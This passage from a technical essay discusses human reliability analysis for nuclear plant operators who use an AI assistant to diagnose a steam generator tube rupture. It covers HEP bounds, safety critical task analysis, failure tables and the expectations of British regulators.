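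Another objection is to how analysts choose their values. Chambers and colleagues found that most of the studies they examined had taken 0.1 from tables in IEC 61511 without evidence that it suited the site. One company had counted the failure of its tank gauge as the start of the accident, then claimed credit for an alarm and operator response that appeared to use the same gauge. The company calculated that the tank needed no further protection. The reviewers concluded that correcting the errors would show that the tank needed a separate safety system, and the company later decided to install one.

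The Energy Institute, which considers a qualitative study sufficient in many situations, warns that over time people come to treat an estimated probability as an accurate measure of risk. This is especially dangerous with an assistant that changes, because a value that engineers chose as a stopgap for one version could still be in the plant's risk assessment several updates later. Chambers adds that concentrating on the number can distract engineers from looking for barriers against the errors they have identified.

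These are good reasons to distrust an unexplained 0.1, but they are weaker reasons to distrust a bound reported with its break-even value. Only one of the 15 studies tested how much its result depended on an assumption, and it varied only one value. If the reactor's risk assessment recorded that the plant fails its target once the operator's human error probability exceeds 0.1, a later reader would know which assumption to check after an update to the assistant. This would be useful even if nobody knew whether the true value was 0.03 or 0.08.

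### When a bound settles the decision

A bound is enough when the plant meets its target with the operator's HEP set to 1 and neither the operator nor the assistant can disable another barrier or cause extra upsets. It is also enough when the plant misses its target even with the full factor of ten credited to the operator's response. The engineers then know, without studying the assistant, that they need another barrier.

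Between these cases, the decision depends on evidence about crews who use the assistant. If the break-even HEP is 0.3, nine representative drills without a failure would support an HEP below that, or 19 if the engineers double the error rate to allow for stress. If the break-even HEP is 0.1, the plant would need 29 drills, or 59 with the same allowance for stress. A plant could run that many once, but if the supplier often updates the assistant, an automatic shutdown may be cheaper than repeating the drills.

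A plant also cannot use a bound to determine whether the assistant is an improvement. Suppose operators fail 2 times in 100 without it and 9 times in 100 with it. Both rates are below 0.1, so the reactor meets its target either way, even though operators with the assistant fail to stop more than four times as many upsets.

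## Analysing an assisted task without assigning a number

Engineers can learn a lot about how a task might fail without estimating how often it will. In the process industries, they often use safety critical task analysis, a form of qualitative human reliability analysis set out in the Energy Institute's *Guidance on human factors safety critical task analysis* (2020). The analysis lists possible failures and measures against each. For a plant that uses an assistant, this list can show what to change in the design, which a human error probability (HEP) does not do on its own.

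### Choosing the task and breaking it down

The analyst starts from the site's major hazards and looks for tasks in which people could cause a major accident, contribute to one or fail to limit it. These tasks include diagnoses and decisions as well as physical actions. To decide which tasks to study first, the analyst can rate the consequences of failure and the degree of human involvement as high, medium or low. Isolating a ruptured steam generator would probably rate high on both.

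A suitable definition of the whole task is "identify and isolate the ruptured generator". "Tube rupture" is an event, so it gives the analyst nothing to break down. "Ask the assistant" is too narrow because it leaves out noticing the leak beforehand and checking the answer afterwards. The Energy Institute also warns against vague tasks such as "supervision", which analysts should replace with a specific check. "Supervise the assistant" would then become something like "confirm that the generator named in the reply has a rising radiation reading".

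Next, the analyst finds out how operators actually do the task by reading the procedures, interviewing operators and asking them to walk through the task while explaining what they do. The procedure alone can be a poor guide. In an example from the Energy Institute's 2012 guidance on quantified analysis, operators drained water from the bottom of a fuel tank and had to stop when fuel began to come out. The procedure told them to take samples, but none of them did, because they could smell, hear and see the difference, and the drain's funnel made sampling awkward. A walk-through of an assisted task might similarly show that operators type readings from memory, or ask the assistant their question before they open the procedure.

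The analyst then divides the task into steps. For the tube rupture, these could be:

1. Notice the falling water level in the pressuriser and the rising radiation.
2. Consult the assistant: collect the readings, type the question, read the reply and ask a follow-up if necessary.
3. Decide which generator has the rupture: compare the reply with the instruments and agree within the crew.
4. Isolate that generator: shut off its feedwater, then its steam flow.
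5. Confirm that the valves have closed and that no other generator shows signs of a leak.

Steps 2 and 3 may repeat several times. Other safety critical tasks are also exploratory, such as deciding how to repair a leaking gas main, and for these the Energy Institute advises analysts to name the decisions and break those down. The analyst therefore doesn't have to list every question an operator might type. But the breakdown needs a rule for when to stop repeating these steps, for example that the crew returns to the written procedure after three minutes.

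### How the assisted task can fail

A group that includes experienced operators looks for failures by going through the steps with a list of prompts, such as "check omitted", "wrong information obtained" and "operation too early/late". Trying every prompt on every step would take too long, so the group's leader usually picks the most relevant ones. For each failure, the group records the consequences, the chances of recovery and the performance shaping factors. The table shows an illustrative result for a rupture in generator A.

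| Failure | Consequence | How the crew could recover | What makes it more likely | Possible measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Badly posed question: the operator leaves out the radiation reading | The reply concerns a different fault | The reading is still on the panel | Typing from memory under time pressure | A form that fills in the main readings |
| Plausible wrong diagnosis: the assistant names generator B | The crew isolates B while A keeps leaking | A's water level and radiation keep rising | A faulty gauge, or a crew that already suspects B | Two instruments must agree before anyone isolates a generator |
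| Omitted warning: the reply covers the feedwater but not the steam flow | Radioactive steam can still leave A | The written procedure includes both steps | A fluent reply that looks complete | The assistant displays the procedure instead of summarising it |
| Unchecked follow-up: the operator asks how to lower the pressure, taking for granted that B has the rupture | The next action repeats the first error | A colleague reads the instruments again | A long conversation based on one early conclusion | A fresh check of the generator before each new phase |
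| Slow exchange: the crew keeps asking for clarification | The ten minutes run out | The crew stops and follows the procedure | Vague replies | A visible timer and a three-minute limit |

The entries on recovery need testing, because a chance to recover that appears on paper may not exist in practice. Oxstrand and colleagues offer a way to test them for written procedures. In one widely used set of emergency procedures, the crew begins in a general procedure called E-0 and moves to E-3 to isolate a ruptured steam generator. The analyst marks the first step that leads to E-3, every later step that leads there, and any route through other procedures. A crew that believed a wrong diagnosis might miss the first of these points and still reach E-3 from a later one. But a crew that had left the procedure and was following the assistant step by step could miss them all.

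A second person's check can also be weaker than it looks. The Energy Institute gives the example of a busy supervisor who thinks highly of a technician and assumes the work was done properly. An operator who reads the assistant's diagnosis before looking at the gauges may similarly assume the diagnosis is right. The check would be stronger if the operator had to name the generator before seeing the reply.

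The analyst should also consider consequences beyond whether the task succeeded. David Embrey (1992), in *Quantitative and Qualitative Prediction of Human Error in Safety Assessments*, separates three cases: the task fails, the task fails and something else goes wrong too, or the task succeeds but causes harm elsewhere. In his example of the second case, an operator responds to rising pressure in a chemical reactor by trying to clear a blocked pipe, when the real cause is a runaway reaction. Isolating generator B is a similar error, because A keeps leaking and the crew has also taken a healthy generator out of service. An HEP for "ruptured generator not isolated in time" would count this as the same failure as doing nothing.

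### From failures to design measures

The Energy Institute recommends considering measures in a set order taken from HSE. Engineers first ask whether they can remove the hazard, and then whether a more reliable automatic system could do the person's part. If neither is possible, they look for further barriers against the consequences, then for mechanical or electrical devices that ensure the right action. Better training, procedures and working conditions come last. For an assistant, a warning to "always verify the answer" would therefore rank near the bottom.

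An electrical interlock is higher on the list. It could stop crews from isolating any generator with a normal radiation reading, so they could not act on a wrong diagnosis of B. However, new measures can cause new failures. In Halden's complex tube rupture, the radiation readings were missing, and this interlock would have stopped crews from isolating the right generator. Crews would need a way to override it, and the analyst would have to study how they might misuse the override.

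The remedy also depends on the type of error. An operator who knows that the radiation reading is important but forgets to type it has had a lapse. More training is unlikely to help much with lapses, whereas a form that fills in the reading would. However, the form could pass on a faulty gauge's reading, and operators who no longer collect the readings may look at the panel less. An operator who believes a fluent wrong diagnosis has made a mistake, which training can sometimes prevent. But wrong advice misled many of the trained doctors in the Pakistani trial, so a plant should not rely on training alone.

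Once the measures are in place, the plant checks whether they work, for instance by talking to operators after drills. According to the Energy Institute, the findings of a full analysis should stay valid for a very long time at an established plant, with lighter reviews when something changes. Findings about an assistant are less likely to last that long, but some of the table would still apply to a new model, since operators could still forget the radiation reading or run out of time. Reviewing the table would take far less work than running new trials to support an HEP, though a group in a meeting room could easily miss a new kind of error. Before the review, engineers should put their stored test questions to the new model and show the group the replies.

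### Analysis that certifies and analysis that improves

French, Bedford and colleagues (2011), in *Human Reliability Analysis: a critique and review for managers*, give a theoretical argument for analysing a task without a number. They distinguish two uses of human reliability analysis (HRA). A summative analysis estimates the probability of failure, which outsiders use to decide whether to license or buy a system. A formative analysis finds the possible errors and ranks them roughly, and the people who design and run the plant learn how to improve the system by carrying it out. French and colleagues think HRA is probably most useful in the formative role, and that regulators and managers trust its summative results too much.

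They are partly concerned about very small probabilities. If seven barriers are independent and each fails 1 time in 10, all seven will fail together only once in 10 million times. But people's behaviour makes the barriers depend on each other. In 2005, staff found a leak in the THORP reprocessing plant at Sellafield in England. Signs of it had been available for months, but staff had misread or dismissed them because they did not expect such a modern plant to leak. Similarly, if everyone on the tube-rupture crew trusted an assistant because of its good record, several of the recoveries in the table could fail at once.

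French and colleagues object to splitting a system into small parts and studying each separately. Their objection also applies to the table, because safety critical task analysis does this. An analyst can partly correct for it by asking which other tasks depend on the same assistant and whether one belief about the assistant could make several checks fail.

French and colleagues then sort situations using Cynefin, a framework by the management researcher Dave Snowden. The table's last column applies it to the tube rupture.

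| Group | What people know | Possible tube rupture |
|---|---|---|
| Known | They understand cause and effect and can use a practised response | The radiation readings clearly point to one generator |
| Knowable | They understand the causes in general but need more data about this case | The radiation readings are missing, but the water levels would settle the question |
| Complex | Too many causes interact to separate them, except perhaps afterwards | Several faults interact with one another and with the crew's earlier actions |
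| Chaotic | Nothing in their experience explains the events | The signs fit no accident that anyone has imagined |

French and colleagues think current quantitative methods suit known situations and perhaps knowable ones. They see very few hints of how to quantify behaviour in complex situations, and they consider it logically impossible in chaotic ones because nobody yet understands those well enough to model them. Since most technological systems can get into a complex or chaotic state, they conclude that summative analysis is not currently possible for most systems.

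This conclusion is too strong for many of the decisions a plant has to make. French and colleagues worry about claims that the chance of failure is negligibly small, but a plant may only need an upper bound, and a human error probability of 1 is a valid upper bound on failure to act in all four groups. Researchers can also measure failure in a situation they cannot model well. At Halden, they could count the crews that the false level readings misled without a theory that predicted those failures, but only because they had thought of the scenario and could recreate it.

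### Does free text make a known task complex?

An assisted task arguably belongs in the complex group. The operator's wording, the assistant's reply and the crew's trust in it all affect one another, and the cause of a bad reply is often clear only afterwards, as with the headache example in the UK medical trial.

However, crews have always talked to one another in unscripted speech, and analysts have still treated a plain tube rupture as a known task. French and colleagues criticise HRA for neglecting how groups behave, so they could answer that this was a mistake. But they categorise tasks by whether people can work out cause and effect, if necessary by collecting data. Simulator trials with a frozen version of the assistant could supply such data, and French and colleagues themselves suggest using simulators to collect data on novel systems in the known and knowable categories.

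Free text alone therefore seems to move a plain tube rupture from known to knowable. Other changes could make it complex. The model, its documents and the operators' habits might change faster than the plant could test them, so the data would always be out of date. The crew might use the assistant to diagnose a fault that nobody had planned for. Bad advice could also make the accident itself more complex. If a crew isolated B and left A leaking, the plant would be in a less familiar state than after the original rupture.

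The classification is a judgement as well. French and colleagues say the boundaries between the groups are soft, so one analyst could call an assisted diagnosis knowable and another could call it complex. Under their argument, only the first could use an HEP. It would be safer to base the choice to use an HEP on how many representative crews researchers have watched, with which version of the model, and in which accidents.

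### Embrey's objection to absolute numbers

Embrey had made a more practical argument almost twenty years earlier. Most work on human reliability had focused on producing error probabilities for fault trees, and Embrey thought that in many ways "this emphasis on absolute quantification is misplaced". The data were very uncertain, and practitioners said they benefited most from learning where the risks came from and where to spend money on reducing them. Embrey still accepted that numbers mattered for some decisions, such as whether to allow building near a chemical plant.

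One of Embrey's examples is a storage tank that lorries fill with flammable liquid. A fault tree gave a frequency of 0.032 major releases per year, nearly all from overfilling. Embrey then supposed that a closer look at the work had shown that workers might also open the wrong valve, because it was poorly labelled and looked like the right one. If they did so about 1 time in 1,000, the frequency would rise to 0.32 per year, or roughly one release every three years.

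Someone had to look at the valves to find the problem, because more accurate HEPs for the original errors would not have revealed it. Similarly, a precise estimate of how often crews follow a wrong diagnosis is of limited use if the analyst never considered the unchecked follow-up. But the valve example also supports quantification, because recalculating the frequency showed how much the badly labelled valve mattered.

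The Energy Institute adds that quantification can take a lot of effort and is poorly suited to deliberate rule-breaking, such as a crew ignoring the three-minute limit. It concedes that task analysis won't solve a serious rule-breaking problem either. The plant would also have to examine its safety culture and management.

### What a list of failures leaves out

The most serious limitation is that the table provides no value for the event tree and cannot show that a plant meets a numerical target. The Energy Institute accepts that numbers can help when the wider risk assessment uses numerical criteria, or when engineers must decide whether a manual or an automatic system is safer. Deciding whether to introduce an assistant requires a similar comparison. Analysts could list the failures with and without it, but the option with more failures listed would not necessarily be the more dangerous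 one.

A qualitative analysis may also contain hidden judgements about likelihood. In Embrey's method, analysts rate working conditions numerically and use the ratings to decide which tasks to study in detail. For a team loading a chlorine tanker, he rated training at 8 and procedures at 5 on a scale of 1 to 9. He rated time stress and distractions at 7 each, but for these a high rating was bad. Under his example rules, analysts may stop analysing a task if it is rare and the conditions are good, even when an error would have severe consequences.

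A tube rupture is rare and severe. An analyst who thought highly of the assistant could rate the conditions as good and stop before finding any of the failures in the table. Embrey warns that screening can miss significant hazards and says that each organisation needs its own rules. Still, deciding to stop amounts to believing that errors are unlikely, and stating that belief as an HEP of 0.01 would at least let others challenge it.

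Analysts also disagree in qualitative work, and these disagreements contribute to the differences in HEPs that Oxstrand and colleagues describe. Leaving out the HEPs would hide the effect of the disagreements without resolving them. However, qualitative differences are often easier to handle. If one team lists the omitted warning and another lists the slow exchange, the plant can protect against both, whereas if the teams give HEPs of 0.02 and 0.5, the plant has to find out which team understood the task better.

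The Halden study offers some evidence that good qualitative work improves the numbers. One method it tested was HEART, which has a reputation for being quick and crude. The analyst chooses a base probability for a general type of task and adjusts it for the conditions. The analysts who used HEART report in *Qualitative analysis makes simple HRA methods a competitive alternative* (2010) that its results were highly competitive, and they credit their initial qualitative analysis. They were judging their own work, and a single application of HEART cannot separate the effect of that preparation from the effect of their skill. But the NRC reached a similar view about simple methods in general.

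For an assisted crew, this is a reason to watch operators use the assistant before choosing a calculation method, though data are still needed. The Energy Institute noted in 2012 that a review for HSE had found 72 HRA methods. Of these, 17 were potentially useful to the regulator, and nine of the 17 were publicly available. None of the nine had been conclusively validated, even for ordinary tasks.

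### What British regulators accept

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) does not always require an HEP in a safety case, the document in which an operator argues that its plant is safe. According to ONR's *Human Reliability Analysis* (2022), the need for quantification depends on the type of facility, its complexity and the level of risk. In every case, the operator first has to show through qualitative analysis that people can carry out each important action reliably enough, and any HEP should be based on that analysis.

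A simple facility with little radioactive material might therefore need no HEPs. A power reactor almost certainly would need them, because ONR expects its PRA to cover human errors before, during and after the start of an accident. Analysing a crew's response to a tube rupture would require both a qualitative analysis and an HEP.

HSE, which regulates chemical plants and offshore installations, puts more weight on qualitative work. The Energy Institute reports that HSE expects a qualitative analysis of human performance, although analysts may end up quantifying it when they use a method such as layers of protection analysis (LOPA). The legal duties described in HSE's *Analysing the human contribution to risk in the UK offshore industry* include identifying human errors that could contribute to a major accident and showing that the resulting risks are as low as reasonably practicable. HSE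 lists the Energy Institute's guidance among its references.

A plant that meets its target with a bounding estimate still has a duty to make risks as low as reasonably practicable. Analysts might set every HEP to 1, find that the plant still meets its target, and conclude that it doesn't need a detailed analysis. ONR advises its inspectors to be cautious about this argument. The analysts must first be sure that they have identified all the errors and the dependence between them. Even then, they have not looked for reasonable ways to make people more reliable, and errors may come to be accepted as normal. A form that fills in the radiation reading could therefore be worth installing even at a plant that already meets its target.

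ONR describes its guide as technology neutral, and several of its expectations would apply to an assistant. Inspectors look for a systematic analysis of misdiagnosis and of over-reliance on automated protection. At an existing plant, the safety case can rely on an operator's action only if the operator has enough time, adequate information for the diagnosis, suitable training and a written procedure. The assistant's reply during an accident would hardly qualify as a written procedure, because nobody could have reviewed it beforehand. The plant would need a procedure that works without the assistant, and the analyst would have to examine what crews do when the assistant's advice conflicts with it.
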